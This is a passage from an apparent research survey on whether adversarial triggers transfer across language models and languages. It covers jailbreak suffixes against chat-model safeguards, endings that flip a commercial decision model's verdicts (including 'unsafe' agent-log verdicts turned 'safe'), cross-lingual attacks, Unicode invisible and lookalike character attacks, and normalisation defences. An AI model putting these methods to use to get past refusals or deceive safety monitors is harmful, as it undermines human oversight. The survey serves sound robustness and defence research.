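| Negative reviews | 82.6 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| Sentence pairs, entailment | 89.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sentence pairs, neutral | 86.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Sentence pairs, contradiction | 79.8 | 26.8 | 23.0 |

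Making the triggers fluent lowered attack success by about 13 points on positive reviews, 7 points on negative reviews and at most about 5 points on sentence pairs. It made the triggers harder to notice, but people still often found the altered texts odd. When people compared the two kinds of trigger directly, 78% of their judgements favoured the natural one. When they saw a complete altered text on its own, they called it natural 44% of the time and unnatural half the time. They called texts altered by the 2019 method natural 23% of the time, and genuine texts 83% of the time.

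The 2026 paper *Universal Adversarial Triggers* seems to remove this trade-off. Its method keeps only word sequences that match common grammatical patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and penalises phrases that a language model finds unlikely. Its three-word triggers reduced accuracy from 91% to as low as 4% on positive reviews, and from 89% to 12% on negative reviews. In the same paper, the 2019 method reduced accuracy to 9% on both.

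Those figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the paper allowed sentiment words. One of its triggers for positive reviews is "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A person who read that before a favourable review might well call the whole text negative, or at least mixed. The paper's baselines support this reading, since writing "bad" three times left accuracy at 38%. Song and colleagues barred sentiment words, so their triggers give a better estimate of how much requiring fluency weakens an attack.

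The 2026 paper is more useful on defence. It describes training the model over 100 rounds, each using reviews that contain newly built triggers. Accuracy under a fresh attack rose from 3% to 49% in the results table, though the abstract gives the starting figure as 12%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews did not fall.

### Transfer between question-answering models

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the usual measure of transfer. If P adversarial examples mislead the model they were built on, and Q of those also mislead another model, the transfer rate is Q / P. In the toy example above it is 1/6, or 17%. The rate does not show how often the attack misled the first model. If a trigger misleads one model on 10 texts in 100, and another on 5 of those 10, the transfer rate is 50%, although only 5 texts in 100 mislead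 both.

The triggers that Wallace and colleagues tested in 2019 transferred unevenly between models. They attacked models that answer a question by copying words from a paragraph. Each trigger contained a false answer, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and an attack succeeded only if the model copied exactly those words. The "where" trigger succeeded on 46.7% of questions for the model it was built on, but on only 5.9% to 9.4% for three other models. The "when" trigger transferred better, succeeding on 44.0% of questions for the original model and 18.0% to 31.4% for the same three models.

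Building the "where" trigger on two copies of the original model, trained from different random starting points, raised its success rate on one of the other models from 5.9% to 30.7%. The rate rose from 9.4% to 14.4% on a second model and fell from 9.4% to 8.4% on a third. Deleting some of the trigger's words then raised its success rate on the first of these models to 51.3%, so the longer version contained words that helped only against the original. The researchers chose which words to delete by querying the model under attack, so this result does not count as an attack without access to the victim.

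Triggers for text generation also transferred between models. One trigger made a small version of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, produce racist text, and it had the same effect on a version three times the size. Subhash and colleagues later found that the same trigger worked on OPT-350M, a model from a different developer. These are single cases, and the models had no safety training.

### Transfer between text classifiers

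The broadest test of classifiers is by Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. They trained 63 models on the same data, varying the network design, the way of splitting text into tokens, the embeddings and the number of layers. They then attacked each model with word replacements chosen separately for every text, and checked how many of 500 successful examples also misled each of the others. On news topics, with one of their two attack methods, the average transfer rate was about 35%:

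| Examples built on | Transfer to LSTM (%) | To two-way LSTM (%) | To convolutional network (%) | To BERT family (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| Two-way LSTM | 38.7 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| Convolutional network | 34.3 | 33.4 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| BERT family | 35.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

Fewer than half the examples transferred, even between models of the same design. Examples built on BERT-type models misled LSTMs about 36% of the time, while those built on LSTMs misled BERT-type models only 19% of the time. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT-type models spread their attention over more words, so changing a few words affects them less.

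Tokenisation mattered most of the four factors, for both datasets and both attack methods. The baseline was the transfer rate between two models that differed only in their random starting point. On news topics, a different way of splitting text into tokens lowered the transfer rate by 28.6 points, compared with 19.7 for a different network design, 8.5 for different embeddings and 6.6 for a different number of layers.

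Yuan and colleagues then tried to make a more universal attack. They chose six models whose adversarial examples, taken together, transferred well, and used them to write a list of replacement rules. Each rule applies to texts with a given correct label and replaces one word with a near-synonym, for example "average" with "mediocre" in positive reviews. To attack a new text, they applied the highest-ranked rules that fitted it, changing up to 30% of its words without querying the victim model.

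The rules succeeded 69.0% of the time on news topics, on average over all 63 models, almost the same as an attack that queried the victim model 176 times per text (69.1%). On film reviews the average was 87.7%. The rules did much worse against BERT, with 33.0% on news and 58.3% on reviews. In a further experiment on entailment, they misled three models that were not used to write the rules 68% to 74% of the time.

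This is the closest any of these classifier studies comes to an attack that works across both inputs and models, but a rulebook makes a different change to each text, so only the method is universal. The attack also failed against BERT on two-thirds of the news items, so it cannot have worked against all 63 models on much more than a third. In one story about tax cuts, changing "keep" to "preserve" and "President" to "Chairman" made every model assign the wrong topic.

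Natural triggers also transferred to some extent. Song and colleagues tested triggers made for an LSTM on a BERT classifier, whose accuracy fell by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. Triggers made for BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 41 and 25 points, respectively. Moving triggers between models trained on two different collections of film reviews lowered accuracy by 18 to 34 points. This last test matters because most transfer experiments train every model on the same data, so the models may have learned the same misleading patterns.

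### Published examples on a commercial service

A deployed system differs from these test models in both training data and design. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, submitted adversarial examples from nine earlier papers to ParallelDots' sentiment service. The service misclassified only a few of them, and the researchers concluded that the examples transferred poorly.

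The test by Wang and colleagues was informal. They give no counts, so a transfer rate can't be calculated, and most of their examples were made for individual texts. The one success they illustrate replaces "I" with "Excellent" in a negative text, a strongly positive word that may affect a human reader too. Still, an attacker who cannot inspect a service would start this way, with examples that worked elsewhere, and the result fits the modest transfer rates that Yuan and colleagues measured in better-controlled experiments.

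### Chat models

In 2023 Zou and colleagues reported that triggers they had built on open chat models also got past the safeguards of other models, including commercial ones. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested that claim on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They used an automatic classifier to judge the answers, and counted how many more unsafe requests a model answered harmfully with a trigger than without one. For each group of models used to build triggers, they built three triggers and averaged the results.

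Triggers built on the same groups of models as in the 2023 work had some effect on other models, MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but on average had no effect on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling. Triggers built on one size of the Llama 2 chat model did not work on the other size.

Meade and colleagues found that a model's vulnerability to triggers depended mainly on how developers had trained it to refuse. Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling had undergone preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Others had only learned to imitate example answers, including refusals. Triggers took effect faster and succeeded more often on these models, and transferred to them more easily.

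This could have been a difference between model families, so a comparison of two models with the same base is especially useful. The researchers trained the base version of Llama 2 to imitate the answers of the official chat version. In ordinary tests, the copy seemed almost as safe as the original, with harmful answers to 0.2% of unsafe requests compared with 0.0%, but it was far more vulnerable to triggers. The difference must come from the later training, though it could reflect the amount of that training as well as its kind, since the developer's effort was much larger.

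Triggers generalised better across inputs than across models. When a trigger worked on an imitating model, it usually also worked on requests that were not used to find it, including requests on other subjects. An attack that works on almost any input to one chat model can therefore fail on another.

The study used one attack method and stopped each search after 24 hours. Meade and colleagues claim only that this method does not reliably find transferable triggers, not that such triggers are impossible. They also reproduced some of the 2023 results, including transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put less weight on results from commercial models, because a company may have blocked known triggers or added filters without announcing it.

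### Models from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments have looked at errors in reasoning and decisions as well as refusals. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added short, irrelevant sentences to maths problems. They found the sentences by testing them on DeepSeek V3, a relatively cheap model, and then used them on reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before answering), including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. According to heise's *Cats irritate reasoning models*, a remark that cats spend most of their lives asleep doubled the chance of a wrong answer to simple problems, and three such triggers together raised it by more than 300%.

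These sentences are fluent, leave the correct answer unchanged and work on models they were not optimised for. But the figures are relative increases in error rate. If a model normally gets 2% of simple problems wrong, doubling that gives 4%, and a 300% increase gives 8%. The model would still solve more than nine problems in ten, so an attack can cause a large relative increase and still be far from working on "nearly all inputs".

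*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) found a much stronger effect on unseen inputs in Jev, TypeSafe's commercial model, which appeared in September 2026. Jev is a typed decision model. A developer gives it a question and a set of permitted answers, and it returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. *FlipJev* searched for one short ending per dataset that would change Jev's answers. Each search used 10 documents and only the probabilities Jev returned. The endings could not contain words that named the subject of the question, so the correct answer stayed the same.

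On nine datasets, including news, patents and court decisions, these endings flipped the answer on 114 of 264 unseen documents, or 43% (95% confidence interval 37% to 49%). The rate ranged from 10% to 67% across datasets. A neutral note of the same kind flipped none. Ordinary instructions placed inside a document had changed none of Jev's correct answers in 10,240 tests, so the standard tests had missed this weakness. In a separate test on records of what AI agents had done, one ending changed 9 of 30 correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe".

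Liu and colleagues also tested each ending on the other eight datasets, which came with different questions. The endings flipped 18% of documents there on average, but one ending, built on full scientific papers, flipped 90% to 100% of the documents in five other datasets. In two of those five, news texts and scientific abstracts, the endings built for those datasets had flipped only 10%, so the searches there had missed a far more effective ending. A low success rate may mean only that the search was poor, and this also applies to the 24-hour searches on chat models.

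All of this transfer was between tasks within a single model, Jev. Liu and colleagues tested no other typed decision model because Jev was the only closed commercial one at the time, so their results don't show whether the same endings would work on other models.

### Few models, and almost all in English

None of these studies could have established a model-universal attack, even with perfect results. If a trigger worked on all 13 models drawn at random from a large class, researchers could be 95% confident only that it works on at least 79% of the class, because 0.79^13 is about 0.05. To be equally confident that it works on at least 95% of the class, they would need to test 59 models with no failures.

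Real samples are weaker than this because researchers don't choose models at random, and many of the models are related. Seven of the 13 models that Meade and colleagues tested come from Meta's Llama line. The 63 classifiers of Yuan and colleagues are combinations of a few designs, and for each task they were all trained on one training set. Wallace and colleagues also used a single dataset per task and left triggers that work across datasets to future research. A trigger may transfer between related models because of what they have in common, so failures to transfer between them, as with the two sizes of Llama 2, are strong evidence against easy transfer.

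Nearly every input in these experiments is in English, as are the triggers. In the entailment experiments, the triggers exploited habits of the people who wrote one English dataset. The writers of an Arabic or Chinese dataset would have different habits, so models trained on it could be just as vulnerable, but to different words. Tokenisation, the factor that most affected transfer between English classifiers, also varies between languages. Chinese is written without spaces between words, and Arabic attaches prepositions and pronouns to neighbouring words.

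## Experiments that carry an attack from one language to another

The experiments on triggers used almost only English text, so they don't show whether a single attack can work in several languages. Researchers who have tested this use "cross-lingual" for three kinds of experiment, each of which tests something different.

In one film review, Jin and colleagues replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances". An attacker could *reuse* this change by giving the same English words to a model that otherwise works in another language. The attacker could also *translate* the altered review into Chinese and test whether a model still gets it wrong, or *rebuild* the method by running the whole search again on Chinese reviews with Chinese synonyms, which would lead to different changes.

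Only reusing or translating an attack tests whether the same attack works across languages. A rebuilt attack shares only its method with the original, although it can show that models for two languages have the same type of weakness. Failures are hard to interpret because the model may still be just as weak as its English counterpart. A translated attack may fail because the translation software removed the change, and a rebuilt attack may fail because the new language has no good list of synonyms.

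### Distracting sentences in seven languages

Rosenthal, Bornea and Sil (2021), in *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?*, tested both reuse and translation. They attacked multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on text in about 100 languages, after training it further on 87,000 English examples to answer questions by copying words from a passage. The test set had matching questions and passages in English, German, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Vietnamese and Chinese. The question and passage could be in different languages, which gives 49 combinations.

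The attack adds one misleading sentence at a random place in the passage. A program turns the question into a statement and fills in a wrong answer, so "What is the oldest cafe in Paris?" becomes "X is the oldest cafe in Paris", where X is a random name. In another version, the program also changes a name from the question, such as the city, so the sentence answers a different question. The program writes every sentence in English, and software then translates them into other languages.

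The table gives the model's average F1 score over all 49 combinations. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Language of the added sentence | Sentence answers a different question | Sentence gives a wrong answer to the same question |
|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| Language of the question | 15.7 | 7.5 |
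| English | 27.7 | 17.2 |
| German | 33.1 | 23.2 |
| Language of the passage | 36.3 | 24.8 |
| Chinese | 37.8 | 29.5 |

The middle column is safer evidence than the right-hand column, where the passage contains two answers to the question and a reader with no outside knowledge might not know which to believe. Rosenthal and colleagues did check that people notice the added sentences. Two native speakers looked at 100 English passages and correctly identified the added sentence, or said there was none, 95% of the time without seeing the question and 99% with it.

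In this test, adding an English sentence cut the score by almost half, whatever the languages of the question and passage. It did more damage than adding a translation that matched the passage. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the model prefers answers in English and in the language of the question. The preference for the question's language may come partly from shared words. An added sentence built from the question and left in the same language repeats most of the question's words, but when the passage is in another language, the text around the true answer shares almost none of them. The experiment can't separate the effect of shared words from a preference for the language itself.

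This attack is not a universal trigger, because every question gets its own sentence. The paper gives no separate scores for Arabic. It claims that Chinese sentences became much more damaging after the model was trained on translated examples, but its two main results tables conflict on this point. One lists 20.3 as the score with Chinese sentences, and the other lists it as the score with sentences in the language of the question.

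Protection also carried over to languages in which the training data contained no distracting sentences. When the researchers added passages with English distracting sentences to the training data, the score under attack in the question's language rose from 15.7 to 44.5, while the score on unaltered passages fell by two points.

### One altered image and twelve languages

Models that describe pictures allow a purer test of reuse. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) altered images so that a model would describe them badly in one language, then asked for descriptions of the same images in other languages. Their test material covers 12 languages, including Arabic and Chinese, but one of the two models they attacked handles only ten of these, and the other handles only six.

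The attack had white-box access and could change each pixel by at most 8 levels on a scale of 255. For each image, it searched for the change that made the correct caption in the chosen language as unlikely as possible. Another language model then scored the new captions against reference captions in the same language, so no score depended on comparing two languages.

Images altered for one language led to much worse captions in all the others, whether the captions were short or long. Attacks built with Bengali captions also worked in English and French. English captions were damaged most by attacks built with English. Attacks built with Chinese also damaged them a lot, while those built with lower-resource languages did less damage.

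Malik and colleagues attribute the transfer to a representation that the languages share inside the model, but the explanation may be simpler. Both models first pass the image through a vision encoder, which turns pixels into numbers for the language model to use. If the altered pixels corrupt those numbers, the language model has a poor description of the picture before it starts writing in any language.

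The result shows that one altered input can cause failures in many languages, but it is hard to apply to text because a sentence, unlike an image, has to change with the language. The attack is also not input-universal, since each image needed its own alteration.

### Translating out of English and back

Translation can accidentally remove an attack. A translator may translate a misspelled word as if it were spelled correctly, or replace an odd synonym with the usual word, and the result may no longer mislead the model. To measure how often this happens, Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, ran six published attacks on English film reviews, translated the altered reviews into Spanish, German or French and back, and gave the back-translated reviews to the same English BERT classifier.

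On average, over 66% of the adversarial examples stopped working after round-trip translation through at least one of the three languages. TextFooler's examples were the most fragile, with about half surviving translation through any single language. Bhandari and Chen therefore suggest round-trip translation as a defence that needs few resources, although a defender would also need to know how many unaltered reviews the classifier gets wrong after translation.

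They then built attacks that better survive translation by including translation in the search. Their method takes an existing word-replacement attack and, for each candidate replacement, translates the whole sentence into the chosen languages and back. It discards any candidate that no longer misleads the classifier, so the remaining examples are certain to withstand translation through those languages.

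The extra condition made the attacks succeed less often. The new versions of TextFooler and two similar attacks succeeded on 60% to 75% of the texts on which the originals had succeeded. They also usually had to change more words. On short film reviews, the share of words that TextFooler changed rose from 16% to 19%.

The more interesting result concerns languages that the search did not use. Bhandari and Chen built examples to survive two of the languages and tested them on the third:

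| Languages used in the search | Language of the test | Ordinary TextFooler, still misleading (%) | With translation in the search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French and German | Spanish | 50.6 | 72.9 |
| French and Spanish | German | 52.0 | 74.1 |
| German and Spanish | French | 50.8 | 67.0 |

Some changes therefore survive translation in general, not just translation by one particular system. But all three languages are close relatives of English or have borrowed heavily from the same sources, and translating into Arabic or Chinese and back might remove more of the changes. The classifier was also given only English text, so the experiment shows that an altered meaning or emphasis can survive translation through Spanish, but not that the Spanish version would mislead a Spanish classifier.

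### One attack model for several languages

*A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* describes a single model trained to rewrite texts in five languages so that a multilingual classifier will mislabel them. This method falls between translating an attack and rebuilding it for each language. The model changes each text differently but does not need a new search procedure for each language.

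The researchers started with a paraphrasing model and trained it further with several scores at once. One rewarded it for lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct label, another for staying close to the original meaning, and a third for keeping to the original language. Without the language score, the model put a Spanish word into a German review and a German word into a French review.

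The tests used product reviews in English, German, French and Spanish, and tweets in those four languages plus Arabic, but nothing in Chinese. For comparison, the researchers adapted two English word attacks by removing the rules that depended on lists of common words or parts of speech. The new model needed 32 queries per text and did far better than the word attacks at that number, but they often overtook it after 512 queries or more. The weak results in Arabic come from a test set of only about 200 tweets.

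These success rates are probably too high, because only automatic checks determined which rewritten texts counted. A text had to change the classifier's label and pass minimum scores for similarity, fluency and language. One French review describes a new battery as disappointing and barely better than the old one. The attack changed the review to describe the battery as much better, with a similarity score of 0.75, well above the cut-off of 0.6. The classifier then correctly labelled the review positive. One of the adapted word attacks changed "I love that it keeps the wine cold" to "I doubt that it keeps the wine cold", with a similarity score of 0.92. Neither rewrite is an adversarial example, since a human reader would change the label as well.

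### Rebuilding a word attack for 70 languages

The largest rebuilding experiment, *Beyond Weaponization* (Lent, 2025), adapted TextFooler to as many as 70 languages and language varieties. Eight have plenty of data, 33 a medium amount and 29 little. Word attacks had rarely gone beyond English and a few other well-supported languages because they depend on tools that most languages lack. Character attacks don't carry over directly either, since deleting a character at random looks like a typing error in English but can change the meaning in Chinese.

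Lent found a gap at almost every step of TextFooler:

| Step in the English attack | Tool it needs | Multilingual version |
|---|---|---|
| Leave very common words alone | List of common words | Step dropped, because most languages have no list |
| Find up to 50 near-synonyms | Word embeddings tuned for synonyms, in English only | General-purpose embeddings called FastText, available for 157 languages, with the similarity cut-off lowered from 0.7 to 0.6 |
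| Keep the same part of speech | Part-of-speech tagger | Step dropped, because only 45 of the 70 languages had one readily available |
| Choose the version closest in meaning | Sentence encoder, which turns a sentence into numbers for comparison | Step dropped; the first version that changes the label wins |

General-purpose embeddings are a weak substitute for the synonym tool because they place words that occur in similar contexts close together, and opposites such as "hot" and "cold" often do. Lent dropped the other steps because many of the 70 languages lacked the tools, and used the same reduced procedure for Arabic and Chinese, which do have taggers and sentence encoders. The experiment therefore does not show how well an attack with the best Arabic or Chinese tools would perform.

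Two datasets supplied texts in all 70 languages. Taxi1500 contains Bible verses on six topics, and SIB200 contains sentences from Wikimedia sites on seven topics. They have only 860 and 701 training texts, respectively, while the English datasets in earlier studies have tens or hundreds of thousands. The attacked models were four sizes of Goldfish, a family of models each trained on one language, and four multilingual models. Lent trained each classifier three times from different random starting points, for a total of over 3,000 classifiers, and attacked an average of 134 texts per classifier.

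The main results cover the 45 languages that all eight models know. Eight of these have little data, 30 a medium amount and seven plenty. The columns give average attack success rates in percent:

| Model | Bible, little data | Bible, medium | Bible, plenty | Wikimedia, little data | Wikimedia, medium | Wikimedia, plenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 5 MB of text | 84 | 85 | 82 | 84 | 90 | 77 |
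| Goldfish, 10 MB | 77 | 84 | 77 | 84 | 85 | 75 |
| Goldfish, 100 MB | 62 | 73 | 70 | 56 | 54 | 43 |
| Goldfish, 1,000 MB | 65 | 73 | 70 | 50 | 45 | 34 |
| Multilingual BERT | 63 | 72 | 68 | 57 | 50 | 45 |
| XLM-R base | 54 | 62 | 56 | 44 | 41 | 29 |
| XLM-R large | 58 | 64 | 58 | 39 | 34 | 26 |
| Glot500 | 52 | 58 | 54 | 42 | 45 | 33 |

Languages with less data were not always easier to attack. On the Wikimedia sentences, they were more vulnerable than the best-resourced languages for every model. On the Bible verses, however, they did as well as the best-resourced ones or better for seven of the eight models, and the medium group was the most vulnerable throughout. Small differences between groups mean little, because the groups are small and the rates varied a good deal within them, with standard deviations of up to 22 points.

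The size of the model and of its training data had a clearer effect. On Wikimedia sentences in well-resourced languages, the attack success rate fell from 77% for the smallest Goldfish models to 26% for XLM-R large, the biggest model in the study. But the smallest Goldfish classifiers labeled only about four in ten unaltered test sentences correctly, compared with nearly nine in ten for XLM-R large. A classifier that inaccurate is likely to change its answer for almost any reason, so part of the drop in success rate comes from XLM-R large being better at the task itself.

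Lent also asked whether training a model on many languages protects it from attacks. Glot500, which covers 511 languages, resisted attacks on Bible verses better than the larger XLM-R, and Lent takes this as a sign that broad language coverage helps. Another possible explanation is that Glot500's training data included Bible text, but Lent did not check this. Three other models, covering between 4 and 26 languages, did not consistently do better than single-language models of similar size.

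As a second attack, Lent translated each text into Zulu and back. Bhandari and Chen proposed this kind of procedure as a defence, but Lent applied it to clean text in the hope that translation errors would mislead the classifier. It succeeded much less often than the word attack. With XLM-R large, for example, it succeeded on 11% of Wikimedia sentences in well-resourced languages, compared with 26% for the word attack. Lent warns that studies relying on machine translation may underestimate how vulnerable models are. The comparison is uneven, however, because the word attack queries the classifier repeatedly as it tries different changes, whereas the round trip produces only one altered text.

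#### The human check

Fluent speakers of eight languages (English, simplified Chinese, Hindi, Hungarian, Bengali, Danish, Haitian Creole and Norwegian), one per language, each reviewed ten successfully altered Wikimedia sentences. Of the 80 sentences, 75 (93.75%) kept their original topic, but only 29 (36.25%) were both fluent and grammatical. The rest were awkward (31.25%), ungrammatical (16.25%) or both (16.25%).

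Just over a third of the changes were true synonyms, a quarter were typing errors, and about a third fell into a mixed category that included wrong word endings, stray symbols and some opposites. The high share of unchanged topics is weaker evidence of preserved meaning than it seems, because a sentence about sport is still about sport after a word is replaced with its opposite. The same change would make a film review unusable for sentiment classification.

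The success rates therefore measure how well models handle noisy text more than how well they handle text a reader would accept as normal. Requiring fluent sentences would lower the success rates, though probably by less than the 36.25% figure implies, because a search that rejected clumsy replacements could try others.

Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, address this problem by having people help generate the examples, because they found that automated attacks often produce invalid or ambiguous texts. They adapted three attack methods to Tibetan script and used them to build the first robustness benchmark for Tibetan. This approach gives better examples than a reduced English method, but it takes much more work per language and would be hard to repeat for 70 languages.

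#### Arabic and Chinese

Lent's appendix lists two varieties each of Arabic and Chinese. The resource classes are those of Joshi and colleagues, in which 5 is the highest:

| Variety | Resource class | Models that cover it, out of 8 | Models that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 5 | 8 | None |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 4 | Largest Goldfish, multilingual BERT, both sizes of XLM-R |
| Simplified Chinese | 5 | 8 | None |
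| Traditional Chinese | 5 | 7 | Largest Goldfish |

The paper's tables give success rates only as averages over groups of languages. The "plenty" columns average standard Arabic and simplified Chinese with English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish, so the tables don't show separate results for either. A chart compares models language by language, but only for the languages of three models built for Indian languages, Slavic languages and China's minority languages. The human check included ten Chinese sentences and no Arabic ones.

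Lent could test only half the models on Egyptian Arabic. The three multilingual models left out include XLM-R large, which had the lowest attack success rates on Wikimedia sentences. Speakers of Egyptian Arabic therefore have fewer suitable models to choose from than standard Arabic's top ranking suggests.

### Invisible and lookalike characters

The attacks above are all hampered by the differences between languages' words. Attacks that change how characters are encoded avoid this problem. The Unicode standard gives every character a number, and a model receives these numbers while a reader sees only the shapes on the screen. The Latin letter x and a Cyrillic letter look the same but have different numbers, and some characters have a number but no visible shape.

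*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) replaced letters with similar-looking ones. It made an early argument that such visual attacks apply directly to other languages and tasks, because they need no linguistic knowledge beyond the characters themselves. *Fall of Giants* (2021) tested zero-width characters on commercial text services and identified 24 that could disrupt them. Criminals had already used such characters in 2018 to get malicious links past an email filter.

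*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest study. It used four kinds of change: adding invisible characters, replacing characters with lookalikes, adding control characters that alter the display order, and adding extra characters along with commands that delete them from view. For each text, a search program tried the change in different places, guided only by the model's output.

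The attacks targeted eight models that translate, detect toxic comments, judge entailment, find names or classify sentiment. A single change significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three changes made most of them useless. The attacks also affected commercial systems from companies including Google and Microsoft. Every system tested was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change, and most were vulnerable to all four. In one entailment example, a few invisible characters lowered a model's confidence in the correct answer from 99.8% to 0.3%.

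The effect comes from both the model and the software around it. An unfamiliar character can make a tokeniser split a word into unusual pieces or replace it with a marker for "unknown". Search engines had the same weakness. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but when Boucher and colleagues added 250 invisible characters to the phrase, it returned none. They reported the problem to Google.

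These attacks come closest to being language-independent, because the attacker needs no synonyms, tagger or translator. They still fall short of a universal attack in three ways. First, the search chose the positions separately for each text, so the experiments did not test one fixed change on many inputs. Second, the examples in *Bad Characters* all have English input. Third, the same character can have different effects in different scripts. The zero-width non-joiner, which keeps neighbouring letters from joining, is invisible between two English letters but leaves a visible break between two Arabic letters that normally connect. The available lookalikes also depend on the script, so an attacker who swaps letters needs a different list for each.

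### Normalisation and its limits

Encoding attacks have a direct countermeasure in *normalisation*, which converts text to a standard form before the model reads it. Write n for the normalising program, x for the original text and x′ for the altered one. If n(x′) = n(x), then for any model F

F(n(x′)) = F(n(x)).

The model receives identical input in both cases, so the change cannot affect its answer. This holds for every model and language without retraining, whereas adversarial training does not guarantee that the change will have no effect.

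The difficulty is writing a program for which n(x′) = n(x) is true and which leaves ordinary text intact. Deleting every suspicious character is not enough, as the four kinds of change show:

| Change | What the program has to do | What a crude filter could damage |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Delete them where they have no function | Scripts that use them to control how letters join |
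| Lookalike letters | Map each one to the letter a reader would expect | Ordinary words in the other alphabet, such as Russian words in Cyrillic |
| Control characters that alter the display order | Work out the order a reader sees and store the text that way | Text that mixes Arabic or Hebrew with English |
| Extra characters with delete commands | Carry out the deletions | Very little |

A filter that only removed the control characters would not undo the last two changes. If an attacker stores "1234" as "4321" and adds a command to reverse it on screen, deleting the command leaves the model with "4321". Likewise, removing a delete command without applying it leaves the unwanted letter in the word.

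Some scripts need characters that a crude filter would remove. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which tested similar changes on computer code, describes the zero-width non-joiner as a character that normally keeps apart two characters that would otherwise join. Persian, which uses the Arabic script, has it in many everyday words to separate a prefix or ending from the rest. If a filter deletes it, the letters join and the word is misspelled. Standard Arabic seldom needs it, so developers who test a filter only on standard Arabic could miss the damage to Persian.

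Control characters for display order have a similar use. Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, but an Arabic newspaper article may quote an English phrase, which runs from left to right. Unicode has rules for displaying such mixed text, and writers can add control characters where the rules give the wrong result. A program that treated all of these characters as attacks would flag ordinary Arabic text far more often than ordinary English text.

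A more careful program can decide based on context, keeping a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect and deleting it everywhere else, including between English letters, where it has no effect. For lookalikes, it can use the Unicode Consortium's published lists of characters that share a shape or that people often confuse. With these lists, it can correct a single Cyrillic letter in an otherwise Latin word and leave entirely Cyrillic words unchanged.

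Boucher and colleagues also explored another defence, which draws the text as an image and reads it back with character-recognition software. The model then gets the text a person would see, whatever the stored characters were. This deals with all four changes at once, but it takes more computing time, and any recognition errors end up in the model's input. Character recognition is also more accurate for some scripts than for others, so this defence would introduce more errors in some languages.

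A classifier's operator has to do this cleaning, because messaging systems may not. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam detection, researchers sent altered messages by SMS and by RCS, its newer replacement. The invisible and lookalike characters arrived intact, and the messages looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

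## Theory and measurements inside models

Normalisation can remove a known change before any model reads it, and a similar argument shows that no fixed trigger can mislead every possible model. The models people actually build may still share weaknesses that one trigger could exploit. Researchers have investigated this possibility in theory and by measuring models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes between reading a text and producing an answer. Their results give some reason to expect shared weaknesses, but less reason to expect that one string of text could exploit them in every language.

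### The limit on literal universality

Immunity to a trigger is not limited to useless models, such as a classifier that labels every text negative. Take an accurate classifier F and a fixed trigger t, and build a model G that checks whether its input begins with t. If it does, G deletes that copy and passes the rest to F. Otherwise G passes the whole input to F. Then for any input x that does not itself begin with t,

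G(t; x) = F(x) = G(x).

The trigger changes none of G's answers, and G is exactly as accurate as F on ordinary text. Such a model exists for a trigger of any length in any language, so no fixed trigger can mislead every possible model.

The argument depends on the designer of G knowing the trigger in advance. An attacker who then studies G might find a different trigger. So although no single trigger misleads every model, every useful model could still have one that misleads it. The argument is also weaker against attacks that are not fixed strings. A program can delete a known phrase, but it cannot easily undo a synonym attack, because it has no record of which words the attacker replaced.

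In symbols, the claim worth testing is that, for a stated class of models M, a stated set of languages Λ and a source of inputs D_λ for each language λ, one trigger t satisfies

P_{x∼D_λ}[F(t; x) ≠ F(x)] ≥ 1 − δ

for nearly every model F in M and nearly every language λ in Λ, where δ is a small share of inputs. If M contains all possible models, the claim is false. If M contains only current chat models whose developers have never seen the trigger, experiments have to decide.

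### Predictive but fragile features

The main reason to expect shared weaknesses is that models trained on similar data can learn the same shortcuts. A *feature* is any quantity f(x) that a model computes from its input. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is predictive if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is fragile if an attacker can make that average negative by choosing the worst allowed change x′ to each input:

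E[y·f(x)] > 0, but E[min_{x′} y·f(x′)] < 0.

Ordinary training teaches a model to use predictive features, even fragile ones. The entailment triggers of 2019 exploited such a feature. If a word occurs in 90 contradictory sentence pairs and 10 non-contradictory ones, in a dataset with equal numbers of each, seeing the word multiplies the odds of a contradiction by nine, so models of different designs will probably learn to rely on it. An attacker should then be able to mislead all of these models by adding the word to any pair.

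Most of the theory about why attacks transfer between models comes from research on images. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, who found that different image models tend to learn similar fragile features. It also cites work that attributes transfer to other factors, such as the complexity of the models and the similarity of their gradients.

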